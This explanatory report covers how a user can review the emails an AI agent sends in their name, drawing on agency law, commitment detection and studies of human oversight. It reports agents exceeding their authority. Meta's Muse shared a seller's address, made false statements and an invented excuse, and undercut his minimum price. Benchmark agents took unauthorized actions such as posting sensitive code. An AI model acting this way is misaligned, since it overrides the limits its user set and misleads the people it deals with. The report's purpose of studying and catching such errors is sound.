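Newer models did no better on a harder test. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models imitate 100 people who wrote product reviews in a consistent style. Gemini 3 Pro passed as the target author 32.5% of the time, and the other five, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, passed between 0% and 2.5%. Gemini passed largely by copying. Even when the prompt told it not to, it reused 690 sentences word for word, while the reviewers had repeated only 58 between two sets of their own reviews. The reviews were about 700 words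 long, so the rates may not apply to short emails. But an agent that copied this way could send Joan one of Dana's friendly phrases on a day when it didn't fit.

Editing a draft doesn't fully restore the user's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants revised AI text to sound more like themselves, but the result was still closer in style to the AI's writing than to their unassisted writing.

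Users often send an agent's drafts without editing them. The email company Superhuman drafts replies before the user opens a message, basing the tone on earlier conversations. According to AI Central's *The Agentic Mailroom*, users in its trial sent 40% of these drafts within a day, and 60% of those (24% of all drafts) went out unedited. Users found those drafts good enough to send, but the figure doesn't show how recipients took them.

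### Flagging tone with a general classifier

A general classifier estimates whether a message is rude without any information about who will receive it. Jurgens and colleagues tested one, the Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. It caught fewer than 10% of the messages that their annotators had found inappropriate for the relationship. It would probably not flag message 15, which contains no insult.

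They also trained models that took the relationship into account. The best one caught 74% of the inappropriate messages, and 67% of its flags were right. If about 38% of the judgments in the test were "inappropriate", as in the researchers' data overall, the model wrongly flagged about 23% of the appropriate messages. At that rate, with one curt message among 24, Dana could expect about five false flags a day, and only about one flag in eight would be right. She might get fewer false flags than that, because the researchers deliberately chose messages whose fit depended on the relationship, which isn't true of most order confirmations.

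The annotators' initial agreement on appropriateness was only 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it rose to 0.92 after they discussed what the messages meant. Software can't decide for Dana whether a message is appropriate, but it can flag messages for her to check.

Gmail and Outlook also offer tone checks. According to AI Central, these start only when the user opens a message and asks for help, so they wouldn't check an email that an agent sends by itself.

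### Comparing a message with earlier ones

The alternative is to compare the agent's message with what the user has written to the same person before. The software could do this in six steps:

1. Collect the messages that Dana wrote to Joan herself. It should leave out the agent's messages and any drafts that Dana only edited, or the agent's style will gradually become the standard.
2. Remove quoted text and automatic signatures.
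3. Separate replies from new messages, because people often drop the greeting in the middle of a conversation.
4. Record the features of each message, such as its greeting, length, sign-off and any personal remark.
5. Compare the new message with the usual range for each feature.
6. If several features differ, flag the message, give the reason and show an earlier message beside it.

*Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict replies, and separates a writer's general habits from how they write to one recurring contact. No published test appears to measure how often such a comparison catches a wrong tone or wrongly flags a good message, so a vendor that offers the comparison should supply its own figures.

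The method fails with new contacts because it has nothing to compare. A standard formula for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how slowly the evidence builds up. If all *n* earlier messages had a greeting, the estimated chance that Dana would leave it out of the next one is:

1 / (n + 2)

| Earlier messages, all with a greeting | Estimated chance that the next has none |
|---|---|
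| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 30 | 3% |

If Dana has never written to a new customer before, the software can't determine whether a missing greeting is unusual for her emails to that customer. It could compare the message with Dana's emails to other new customers, but it should mark the message "no earlier messages to compare".

The comparison also fails when the occasion calls for a change of tone. Suppose Joan writes that a fire has damaged her boatyard. A cheerful reply would pass because it matches Dana's earlier messages, while the software might flag a sober one. Sorting earlier messages by occasion may not help, because Dana may never have written to Joan about a disaster. It is safer for the software to hold the reply for Dana's approval when the incoming email shows signs of a sensitive occasion, such as a complaint, an illness or a death.

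### Message 15 against three earlier emails

Suppose Dana wrote these invented emails to Joan earlier in the year, each in reply to a question from her:

```
March
Hi Joan,
Yes, both pumps are in stock, and I'll put them aside for you.
Hope Saturday's launch goes well. Send me a photo!
Dana

June
Hi Joan,
Still on for the 12th. I know you have a boat waiting, so I'll
ring if anything slips.
Dana

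September
Hi Joan,
That invoice is the right one. Sorry the layout is so confusing!
Dana
```

The software would find these differences:

| Email | Greeting and sign-off | Words in between | Answers the question directly | Friendly remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Both | 22 | Yes | The launch |
| June | Both | 18 | Yes, with the date | The waiting boat |
| September | Both | 12 | Yes | The apology |
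| Message 15 | Neither | 8 | Only after sending her to another email | None |

The length alone wouldn't justify a flag, since eight words isn't far below September's 12. The missing greeting is also weak evidence, because with only three earlier emails to go on, there is a 20% chance that Dana would have skipped it. The missing sign-off adds less than it seems to, since people who skip the greeting often skip the sign-off too. Together, the four differences make a reasonable case for showing her the message.

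Dana's June reply is the most useful comparison because Joan had asked the same kind of question. Dana gave her the date and promised to ring if it changed. Message 15 doesn't even repeat the date. The flag could read, "No greeting or sign-off, unlike your last three replies to Joan. In June you wrote, 'Still on for the 12th.'" Dana can then decide in a few seconds whether Joan would mind.

### Keeping the tone visible in the digest

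The summary "Confirmed Joan's delivery date" fits the June email and message 15 equally well, because it leaves out the wording that conveyed the tone. Asking a model to add "politely" or "briefly" wouldn't solve this, because Dana would then be reviewing the model's opinion of the tone.

The digest should therefore show the opening and closing lines exactly as the agent sent them. They contain the greeting, the sign-off and often the friendliest or coldest sentence. The sentence that the digest already quotes to reveal a promise usually comes from the middle of an email, so it can't do this job as well. Joan's question belongs there too, because a reply that suits a casual query may be too abrupt for a worried one:

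```
To: Joan Pruitt, Pruitt Boatyard (important client)
She asked: "Sorry to chase. Are we still on for the 20th?"
Opening: "See my last email."
Closing: "The date hasn't changed."
Missing: greeting and sign-off
```

If the opening and closing lines came to 12 words per message, they would add 288 words across all 24 messages, or a little over a minute of reading. A long email can still have a sarcastic sentence in the middle, so Dana should open the full text of any long message to an important client.

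## Spotting a commitment the user did not authorize

A curt email to Joan loses Dana some goodwill, but she can apologize for it. The discount for Colin Ashby is harder to take back, because a customer may be entitled to hold Dana to a promise sent in her name. She needs to find such a promise while she can still withdraw it.

### The keyboard Muse sold

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse handle his sales on Facebook Marketplace. He had listed a Logitech keyboard for CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. He gave Muse his apartment building's address as the pickup location. When Muse asked for permission to send Marketplace messages, Robb chose "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time".

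Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays a Guardian investigation, describes a sale that the seller, Robb, knew nothing about. A buyer named Usman asked on a Saturday whether Robb's keyboard was still available. Muse answered at once from Robb's account, agreed on a price and sent Robb's home address. Usman arrived that evening with his wife and daughter, but Robb was out.

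According to screenshots described by NDTV Profit, Usman reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 he got an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent him an apology in Robb's name, and only after that, late in the evening, told Robb what had gone wrong.

| Message from Robb's account | What it did | What Robb had allowed |
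|---|---|---|
| "Yep still available!" | Confirmed the listing | Replies to buyers |
| Agreement on a price | Accepted an offer | Replies to buyers, though he expected to approve each offer |
| The pickup address | Told a stranger where he lived | Use of the address for the sale, but in his view not sending it to buyers |
| "Yep I'm here!" | Kept Usman waiting | Nothing that covered a false statement |
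| An apology for getting "tied up" | Gave Usman an invented excuse | Nothing about this sale, which he didn't know had happened |

Robb first said he had never approved any of this. He then reviewed the records with Meta and learned that "Allow Always" covered a reply template containing the address, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls." Robb said Meta promised a clearer permission prompt.

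Muse gave Robb a different explanation, writing that it had wrongly combined the pickup location and the permission for automatic replies into permission to share his address. It added, "I never asked for consent." A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, and Meta had the logs. But the two accounts are compatible, because Singleton addressed whether the software had followed the setting, while Robb complained that he hadn't understood what the setting allowed.

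The prompt Robb saw was about a channel, Marketplace messages. It had no separate question about whether Muse could accept an offer, share his address or arrange for someone to visit. Even a permission limited to a single transaction, which Axios reports Muse allows, would have left those questions open.

Muse made a clearer error with another of Robb's items when it suggested to a buyer that he would accept $100 less than his minimum, the Los Angeles Times reports in *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*. Meta acknowledged the error. Robb could prove it easily because he could compare the message with the minimum he had given Muse.

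Telling Muse to behave differently didn't solve the problem. Robb wrote "You gotta never do that again", which TechRadar used as its headline, and Muse promised not to confirm any pickup without his approval. He also told it to stop giving out his address, but he said it then gave the address to five of the friends he asked to test it. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

Usman had thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. Robb has proposed that Meta label such replies "Sent By Muse", according to Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. The two men sorted out the misunderstanding, and Usman came back and bought something else.

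### How often agents exceed their authority

Robb's story spread because a stranger had turned up at his building. An agent that quietly accepts a low price is less likely to make the news, so press reports can't show how common the problem is. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common it was in a simulated environment.

The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked. They turned these into 44 tasks and added 242 variations. For each of the 286 tasks, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which specific actions would go beyond the instruction.

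In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The user hasn't allowed it to post there. In one run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then gave the user the correct fix. A test that checked only the fix would have counted the run as a success.

Zhang and colleagues ran the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They used three agent programs and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents could always complete the task without exceeding the instruction, but nothing blocked them from doing so. Another model judged the logs. A person labeled 100 of the runs without seeing the model's answers and agreed with 97 of its judgments about authority.

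The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The best combination of model, program and effort did so in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%. Four comparisons suggest what makes a difference:

| Comparison | Rate in the first group | Rate in the second group | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% | No |
| Action causes direct harm, or doesn't | 17.9% | 20.8% | No |
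| Attacker's instructions or ordinary pressure | 17.6% | 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent asks the user before finishing, or doesn't | 14.0% | 21.6% | Yes |

Ordinary pressure included vague instructions, a standing setting that conflicted with the current request, and another person who made an unauthorized action sound reasonable. Colin's request for a better price is an example of the last kind. He did nothing wrong by asking, but an agent trying to be helpful may agree to it.

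The last row doesn't prove that asking prevents mistakes, since an agent may ask more often in tasks where it is less likely to overstep anyway. The simulated user also gave consistent answers and never got tired of the questions. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent overstepped and also contacted the user, it made contact only after its first unauthorized action, much as Muse told Robb about the sale after Usman had gone home.

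Dana shouldn't expect her agent to exceed its authority in one message out of five. Every task was based on a known failure and put some pressure on the agent to overstep, and 118 of the 286 included an attacker. Her routine confirmations put much less pressure on the agent. But the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed in advance, so the agents may have taken others. The runs also lasted at most 35 turns, so they couldn't reveal problems that build up over days.

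Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 tasks, running each three times with every agent, and found at least one violation in 24.3% of the pairings of task and agent. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, the figure would be 1 − 0.808³, or about 47%. The same agents were evidently failing repeatedly at the same tasks. If Dana finds one unauthorized discount, she should therefore look for others and set a rule for discounts, because the agent is likely to repeat the mistake in similar conversations.

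Agents can also exceed their authority without sending anything. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed 25,207 runs by 13 models, with no attacker involved. In those runs, agents most often exceeded their authority by collecting more data than the task needed, which a digest of sent messages wouldn't reveal.

### When a message binds the user

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is an American Law Institute summary of US law that many courts follow. Zhang and colleagues quote its definition of agency as a relationship between two persons in which one agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. An AI agent isn't a person, and a comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court might therefore treat message 19 as Dana's own email without considering what she had allowed.

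If a court did apply the rules of agency by analogy, it could hold Dana to the offer on any of three grounds.

The first is actual authority, which covers whatever an agent reasonably believes its principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. Dana gave her agent standing permission to answer customers but never mentioned discounts. A human assistant with the same instructions would probably know to ask before offering one. Robb's case is closer, because someone told to answer every buyer of a CA$15 keyboard might reasonably think they could agree on a price. They couldn't reasonably think the same about an offer $100 below his stated minimum.

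Apparent authority depends on what the other side reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. Dana let the agent write from her account under her name. Colin had asked for a better price and received a plausible answer from the address he always deals with. Any private limit Dana had set for the agent wouldn't matter, since Colin couldn't have known about it. If the email had offered 90% off, he would have had good reason to suspect a mistake.

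Ratification means approving an act afterwards, which has the same effect as authorizing it in advance. Dana could ratify the discount by telling Colin that it stands, or through her conduct, for instance by sending him an invoice at the lower price. Silence can be enough if she knows the facts and a reasonable person in Colin's position would take her failure to object as consent.

The Restatement limits ratification. Dana generally isn't bound by an approval she gave without knowing the important facts. She can't ratify only part of a transaction, so she can't hold Colin to the sale and drop the discount that came with it. She also can't ratify after the other side has withdrawn. Under that last rule, once Usman had abandoned the sale, Robb couldn't have approved it the next day and demanded the money.

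Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did, and an electronic agent can form one with an individual. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms. Dana therefore couldn't escape the deal merely by showing that software wrote the offer and she never read it, but Colin would still have to show that the emails amounted to an agreement.

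### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A message sent on someone's behalf can cost them money even if it doesn't create a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered what the chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt when he asked about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

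Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't decide whether a chatbot can have authority to make a contract. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot was also openly part of a company's website, whereas a personal agent may write as if it were the user. But the reasoning suggests that a reviewer should look for false statements as well as promises. For example, "Yep I'm here!" made no explicit promise, but Usman waited another 11 minutes because of it.

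### How the rules differ by country

Robb lives in Ontario, where the Restatement isn't law. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act also allows contracts through electronic agents, and Canadian courts recognize actual authority, apparent authority and ratification, though the details differ from US law.

In Germany, silence can have the opposite effect. Under section 177 of the German Civil Code, a contract made by a representative without authority has no effect until the principal approves it. If the other side asks the principal to decide, the principal has two weeks to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. But someone who makes an offer in Germany is normally bound by it for a reasonable time unless they have said otherwise, while in most of the US they can withdraw it until the other side accepts.

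Lawmakers are still working out how these rules should apply to AI. Under the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, the other side can't rely on an automated system's action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. This rule would help Dana with an absurd discount but probably not with 10%. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it. The Law Commission of England and Wales noted in a 2025 discussion paper that AI systems have no legal personality and so can't be sued themselves.

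None of these authorities settles what happens when a personal agent goes beyond its user's instructions while writing under the user's name. For a large order, Dana should ask a lawyer who practices where she does business.

### Why a prompt review has legal value

The sooner Dana finds message 19, the more she can do about it under the usual US rules:

| When Dana finds the offer | Her position |
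|---|---|
| Before Colin accepts | She can normally withdraw it |
| After he accepts, but before he acts on it | She can dispute the agent's authority or ask him to agree to a change |
| After he has promised the parts to his own customer | He has a stronger claim, and changing the terms may cost her money |
| After she has known for days and said nothing | He can argue that she ratified it |

The first row has exceptions. For example, a merchant who promises in a signed message to keep an offer open may have to keep it open for the time stated. Message 19 contained no such promise.

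A user who has read about a commitment in the digest can no longer claim not to have known about it. If Dana opens her digest at 4 p.m. on Wednesday and sees "10% off", her silence from then on may count against her. She wouldn't be safer without the digest, because apparent authority doesn't depend on whether she read the message, and under the Restatement a person who approves an act knowing that they lack the facts can still be bound. The digest should therefore make objecting easy, with a button beside each flagged commitment to start a correction to the customer.

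### How the US government handles unauthorized commitments

The US government has a written procedure for promises that employees had no authority to make. Section 1.602-3 of the long-standing Federal Acquisition Regulation text defines an unauthorized commitment as an agreement that isn't binding solely because the government's representative lacked the authority to make it. For example, if an office manager tells a repair company to go ahead with a job that only a contracting officer can agree to, the company does the work without a valid contract.

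The government is in a stronger position than Dana. Under the Supreme Court's 1947 decision in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill*, anyone who deals with a federal official bears the risk that the official has exceeded his or her authority. Apparent authority generally doesn't bind the government, so the repair company may not get paid until an official ratifies the agreement.

An official with the power to ratify can do so only under certain conditions, most of which Dana could adapt:

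| FAR condition | Dana's version for message 19 |
|---|---|
| The government has received, or will receive, a benefit | Would the discount win or keep an order worth having? |
| The official has authority to make such a commitment | Is this Dana's decision, or does she have a business partner to ask? |
| The contract would have been proper if an authorized officer had made it | Would she have agreed to it if the agent had asked? |
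| A contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable | Does the order still make a profit at 10% off? |
| Money is available now and was available at the time | Are there enough parts, and can a driver deliver them by Friday? |

A contracting officer must also recommend payment, and a government lawyer must normally agree. Under the FAR, agencies are to prevent unauthorized commitments as far as possible and not to use ratification in a way that encourages them. The government began replacing the FAR's text in 2025, and agencies have been adopting new wording before the formal rules are final, so contractors should check which version applies to them.

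Dana can adopt two practices from this procedure. First, someone other than the person who made the commitment decides whether to approve it, so the agent should never be able to mark its own promise as accepted. Second, approval is a separate, recorded decision. If she lets the discount stand because she is too busy to object, the agent or its software may later treat her silence as permission for the next one, so she should record "approved for this order only".

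### Detecting commitments in email

Researchers began training software to recognize promises in email long before AI agents could make them. They built on the idea of a speech act, a statement that also performs an action. For example, writing "I'll send it tomorrow" makes a promise that commits the writer to sending it.

In *Learning to Classify Email into "Speech Acts"* (2004), Cohen, Carvalho and Mitchell labeled emails by what the writer was doing, such as requesting, proposing, committing or delivering. Much of the email came from a Carnegie Mellon management course in which 277 MBA students, in about 50 teams, ran simulated companies for 14 weeks. The students exchanged about 15,000 messages, and the researchers labeled some of them.

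In a 2006 paper, Carvalho and Cohen improved on using single words by cleaning up the messages first and having the software look at sequences of words. This lowered its error rate by an average of 26.4% in relative terms, so an error rate of 20% would fall to roughly 15%.

A later study, *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email* (Azarbonyad, Sim and White, 2019), tested whether such software works on email from another company. The software detected commitments reliably in the collection it had learned from, but did worse on a different one. Adjusting for the differences between the collections recovered some of the loss.

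These systems are older than today's language models, which are probably better at recognizing plainly worded promises. More importantly, the systems were meant to remind people of promises they had made themselves, so the software only had to recognize commitments. Dana's software also has to check whether she authorized each one.

Asking that second question removes most of the flags. In Dana's invented outbox, nine of the routine messages confirm an order, a shipment or a meeting time. Message 15 confirms Joan's delivery date, and message 19 makes two new promises. Software that flagged every commitment would flag all 11 of these, and Dana would learn to ignore the flags. If it compared each commitment with what she had allowed, it could flag only message 19.

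### From a message to a flag

The comparison needs a written record of what Dana has authorized. Executives set similar limits for their assistants, but software needs them in a form it can check:

```
Prices:        current price list, no discounts
Delivery:      only dates already in the order system
Meetings:      free times in Dana's calendar, up to one hour
Refunds:       none
Fault, late fees and contract terms: ask Dana
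```

With this record, the software can check each message in six steps:

1. **Read it with the message it answers.** If the whole reply is "Yes, go ahead", the commitment is in the customer's question.
2. **Extract the commitments.** The software looks for promises, acceptances, prices, dates, concessions and waivers.
3. **Quote the words.** It copies the full sentence from the message as sent, and from the customer's message if the meaning depends on it.
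4. **Fill in the details.** It records what the message commits Dana to, the amount, the deadline and any condition.
5. **Find the authority.** It looks for an approval of this exact message or a rule that covers this kind of commitment.
6. **Flag the rest.** It flags a commitment that goes beyond a rule, and also one for which it finds no rule.

A language model can do steps 2 and 4. Ordinary software should do step 5 where it can, by comparing the price with the price list and the date with the order system. The agent shouldn't be the source for what the user authorized. Muse treated a pickup address and permission to send messages as consent to share the address, and an agent that made the same mistake would report that the message was authorized.

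In step 6, the software has to ask when no rule covers a request, because Dana can't list everything a customer might request. Vague instructions like those in Zhang and colleagues' paper are also common in real work.

### Hard cases

Many commitments contain no number, date or word like "promise":

| What the agent wrote | Why it may commit Dana | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| "That should be fine." | The customer had asked, "Can you deliver by Friday?" | Quote the question and treat the reply as a possible acceptance |
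| "I'll see what I can do about the price." | It promises an effort, and the customer may expect a reduction | Show it to Dana, at a lower level than a discount |
| "Sorry, that was our mistake." | It concedes fault, which may matter in a claim for damages | Flag it if the customer reports a loss |
| "Don't worry about the late fee." | It waives money the customer owes | Flag it |
| "As agreed, we'll cover the shipping." | It treats a term as settled, perhaps one that nobody agreed to | Look for the earlier agreement and flag it if there is none |
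| "He'd probably take $100 less." | It reveals that the seller would go below his minimum | Compare it with the minimum and flag it |

"That should be fine" is hard to interpret because it can reasonably mean "I expect so" between colleagues or a yes to a customer who needs the parts. The software can show Dana the question and the answer together without deciding which reading a court would choose. If she doesn't want to promise Friday, she can write back, "I can't confirm Friday yet."

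Reviewers can disagree about where a permission ends. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked an agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. The model judging the run considered these details acceptable context, but the human reviewer thought they went beyond the instruction. Software should show Dana such cases as questions, because a firm verdict either way could be wrong.

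A commitment made by silence is even harder to spot, because there is no sent message to check. Suppose Colin writes, "Unless I hear otherwise by noon Thursday, I'll assume the 10% applies to my next order too", and the agent files the email without answering. Under the usual US rule, Colin can't make Dana's silence count as acceptance just by saying it will. But it can count if the two have done business that way before or if she accepts the benefit of the deal.

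Written confirmations are a particular risk for businesses. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant who receives a written confirmation of a sale and doesn't object within ten days can lose the defense that they never signed anything. The sender would still have to prove that the two sides had agreed.

The software should therefore also search incoming mail for phrases such as "unless I hear otherwise" and "this confirms our agreement". If a message's deadline is approaching and neither Dana nor the agent has replied, the digest should list the message among the commitments, with the customer's words and the time left.

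### Working through message 19

Colin asked for a better price, and message 19 answered, "We can take 10% off this order and have it with you by Friday." Suppose his order comes to $4,000 at list price. The software splits the sentence into two commitments:

| Words in the message | Commitment | What Dana authorized | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can take 10% off this order" | A $400 discount | The price list, with no discounts | Flag: exceeds a rule |
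| "have it with you by Friday" | Delivery by October 16 | Only dates in the order system, which has Tuesday, October 20 | Flag: exceeds a rule |

It doesn't flag "Thanks for your patience." The sentence promises nothing.

Dana first checks whether Colin has replied, by email or any other channel. She then decides whether to keep each promise. If she is happy to give him the discount and can deliver by Friday, she can approve both and tell him so. If she wants to give the discount but can't meet the date, she needs his agreement to the new terms, because she can't approve half of the offer and hold him to it.

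Suppose that she wants neither and Colin hasn't accepted. She phones him, then writes:

```
Subject: Correction to the price and delivery date for your order

Hi Colin,

My AI assistant emailed you this afternoon offering 10% off your order and delivery by Friday. I hadn't approved that offer, and I'm withdrawing it. I'm sorry for the confusion.

The price is still $4,000, and I can deliver on Tuesday, October 20. Does that work for you? If you've already made plans based on the earlier email, please call me before you change them.

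I approve all discounts myself, so please check with me if an email offers you one.

Dana
```

The email names both promises, so Colin can't reasonably think the Friday delivery still stands. It also states the correct price and date, which "please ignore my last email" wouldn't do. The request to call may reveal a promise he has already made to his own customer, which Dana would want to know before deciding how firmly to insist on Tuesday.

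The last paragraph helps with future mistakes. Once Colin knows that Dana approves discounts herself, he will find it harder to argue that he reasonably relied on another discount the agent offers. But if Dana lets the next three unapproved discounts stand, he can reasonably conclude that the agent has authority to offer them.

If Colin has already accepted, she should not send this email, because she may no longer be free to withdraw the offer. She should call him, explain what happened and ask whether he would agree to a later date or a smaller discount. If he says no, honoring the offer would cost her $400 and require a rushed delivery, but a dispute with a regular customer could easily cost her more.

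Dana should send the correction herself and keep it with message 19, Colin's reply and a note of when she found the error. She should then search the agent's earlier emails for other discounts.

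## How well people catch errors when they review

A flag or quotation helps only if Dana recognizes the mistake when she reads it. She always does in the invented example, but in experiments, people who checked an agent's work often accepted wrong results and approved actions that nobody had asked for.

### Checking an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. The agent gives the user a trace, which is a record of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

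In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The final result was still wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart when the cart held only two of them.

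The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable.

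For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and had 12 new participants judge eight answers each, half of them wrong:

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

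The counts in the second row aren't in the paper, but they follow from its averages. Participants caught just over half of the errors with either version. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that they had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The difference was negligible for accuracy (0.18) and large for confidence when people were wrong (0.85). With so few participants, the true confidence effect could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.88. The time saved on caught errors (−0.65) could be due to chance.

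The researchers suspect that the checklist's green check marks raised people's confidence, since the interface showed one whenever the agent judged that it had met a requirement. Dana's digest should therefore leave unflagged messages unmarked. A "checked" label beside message 15 could make her less likely to notice that it was curt.

The participants had to verify facts on unfamiliar websites, which is harder than Dana's task because she knows her customers and her prices. But they had more reason than she does to stay alert, since half of the answers they saw were wrong.

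### Approving actions one at a time

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people stop an agent from doing things they didn't ask for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, including 11 that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond what the user had requested.

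One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. These are the shares of unrequested actions that participants approved when the assistant asked:

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Model chose what to ask | Participant's own rules |
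|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read the user's private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The second group's results are the most relevant to a digest built on flags. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to these participants, along with only three of the required ones, but they blocked just 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw all 18 actions. The prompts described each action neutrally, so a flag that gives a reason, such as "exceeds your price list", might work better, though Yan didn't test that.

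People who wrote their own rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than people who decided on every action, by about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and then said yes when asked. All three groups reported feeling in control.

Some of these approvals weren't mistakes, since a traveler may be glad that the assistant called the airport. But the third group's earlier answers suggest that preference doesn't explain all of them. In 56 cases, a participant was asked to approve an action after answering "never" to a similar question before the simulation. They approved it in 24.

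Participants in the first group spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision. They had no money or reputation at stake, and people may be more careful with their own accounts. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

After the simulated day, participants saw a screen much closer to Dana's task. It listed the actions that had run, with the options "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" and "Not sure" for each one. The paper reports no results from this screen. Those results would show whether people recognize an unwanted action that they approved a few minutes earlier.

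### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Watching an agent can also narrow what a person notices. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing another eight. They could stop the agent by skipping the rest of the recording.

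Participants did better as supervisors in most tasks that left room for improvement. They avoided the pre-ticked box 80% of the time, compared with 33% when working alone. The paper reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results show improvement in only ten, with four tied at 100% and two worse. Some of the improvement was due to Operator, which avoided the trick or stopped to ask the user in every task when the researchers tested it by itself.

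The supervisors also noticed manipulation less often. They reported seeing none in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

A digest has the same weakness, because it shows Dana only the recipient the agent chose. When a name matches more than one contact, the digest entry could add "Your contacts also include Dan Reeve, finance".

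The supervisors' best defense was to stop the agent whenever it did something unexpected, even if they couldn't say what was wrong. Dana can stop a held message this way, but not one that has already been sent.

None of these experiments asked people to do what Dana does, which is to review messages an agent has already sent on the user's behalf and find wrong recipients, wrong tones and unauthorized commitments. Their catch rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors people would catch in a digest. A direct test would need participants who know the recipients, a realistic mix of many good messages and few bad ones, and separate results for each kind of error.

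### Why people miss rare mistakes

Most of an agent's messages will be fine, and that makes the bad ones harder to catch. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

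Later researchers disagreed about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of the misses were hasty key presses, because people who could correct their last answer missed far fewer targets. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more difficult images and found that people missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

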